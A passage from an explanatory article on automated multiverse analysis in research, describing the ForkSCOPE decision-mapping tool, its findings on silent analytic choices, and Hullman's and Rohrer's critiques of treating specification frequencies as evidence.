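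The choice of how to calculate standard errors was more strongly associated with the verdict than any other fork. In runs left out of the model fitting, 36 forks together predicted 29% of the variation in verdicts but only 8% of the variation in the estimated effect (the log odds ratio). These are correlations, because the agents chose their own combinations of options.

The most useful output for detecting selective analysis is the list of silent decisions, which appear in the code but not in the report, although a silent decision may be an innocent omission. Silent decisions made up 7–9% of all decisions, but this share is uncertain because it roughly doubled in one comparison when a different Claude model did the reading. Reading the reports alone recovered about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code, so many of the rest were probably described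 too vaguely to identify.

The tool also shows that a fixed list can miss common decisions, as about 60% of the most common ones had no counterpart in the list the original researchers used. A multiverse built from that list would hold those choices constant and could make the result look more certain than it is.

ForkSCOPE's map varies somewhat between runs. Repeating the last grouping step on identical input gave between 281 and 317 forks, although all 40 forks reached by more than ten analyses in one full build reappeared in another. Mapping the 223 analyses cost $804, eight times as much as the immigration reference distribution. The viewer doesn't show how each option would change a result, which makes it harder to use the map to search for a favorable path. The tool can't recover specifications that an analyst tried but left out of the script.

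### What an automated multiverse lets a reader conclude

Jessica Hullman (2026), in *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, questions how much readers would learn if agents could build a multiverse for every paper. Hullman, a computer scientist who has worked on multiverse software, describes trying this in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*. Claude Code reproduced one of Hullman's own studies, varied its statistical models much faster than a person could have, and summarized the multiverse by how often the results were significant.

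Hullman objects that specifications aren't draws from a probability distribution. If the mathematics course appears to work in 70 of 100 specifications, that doesn't mean there is a 70% chance that it works. Adding 50 near-copies of one specification would change the percentage without adding evidence.

In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman also raise Engzell's objection to the immigration study, that the analyses may have different estimands. They cite a reanalysis of a large multiverse that fixed one estimand and found that much of the variation came from models that were then no longer justified. Authors can also disagree about which specifications to include. Two teams built specification curves from the same three datasets on teenagers' technology use and well-being. One concluded that any association was small, while the other found a substantial negative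 association between social media use and well-being among girls.

These objections apply to the m-value because it is also a frequency across specifications. It is a sound description of how unusual a result is within a stated set, but using it as evidence of selective reporting requires assuming that honest analysts would have chosen specifications in the same proportions as the agents did. Rohrer and colleagues write that "the multiverse is not forensic", since it concerns the analyses someone could have run and doesn't depend on a record of those they did run.

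Hullman also worries that if journals relied on automated robustness checks, authors would plan their papers to pass them, and editors might come to prefer safe, incremental results to more ambitious ones.

Checking a specific claim avoids many of these problems. A reader who wants to know whether a result holds without outliers can run that one analysis without deciding how common such an analysis ought to be. *When AI Analysts Disagree* identified five papers that claimed a result was robust when the replication data did not support the claim. It cautions that such discrepancies do not establish selective reporting or show what the author intended.
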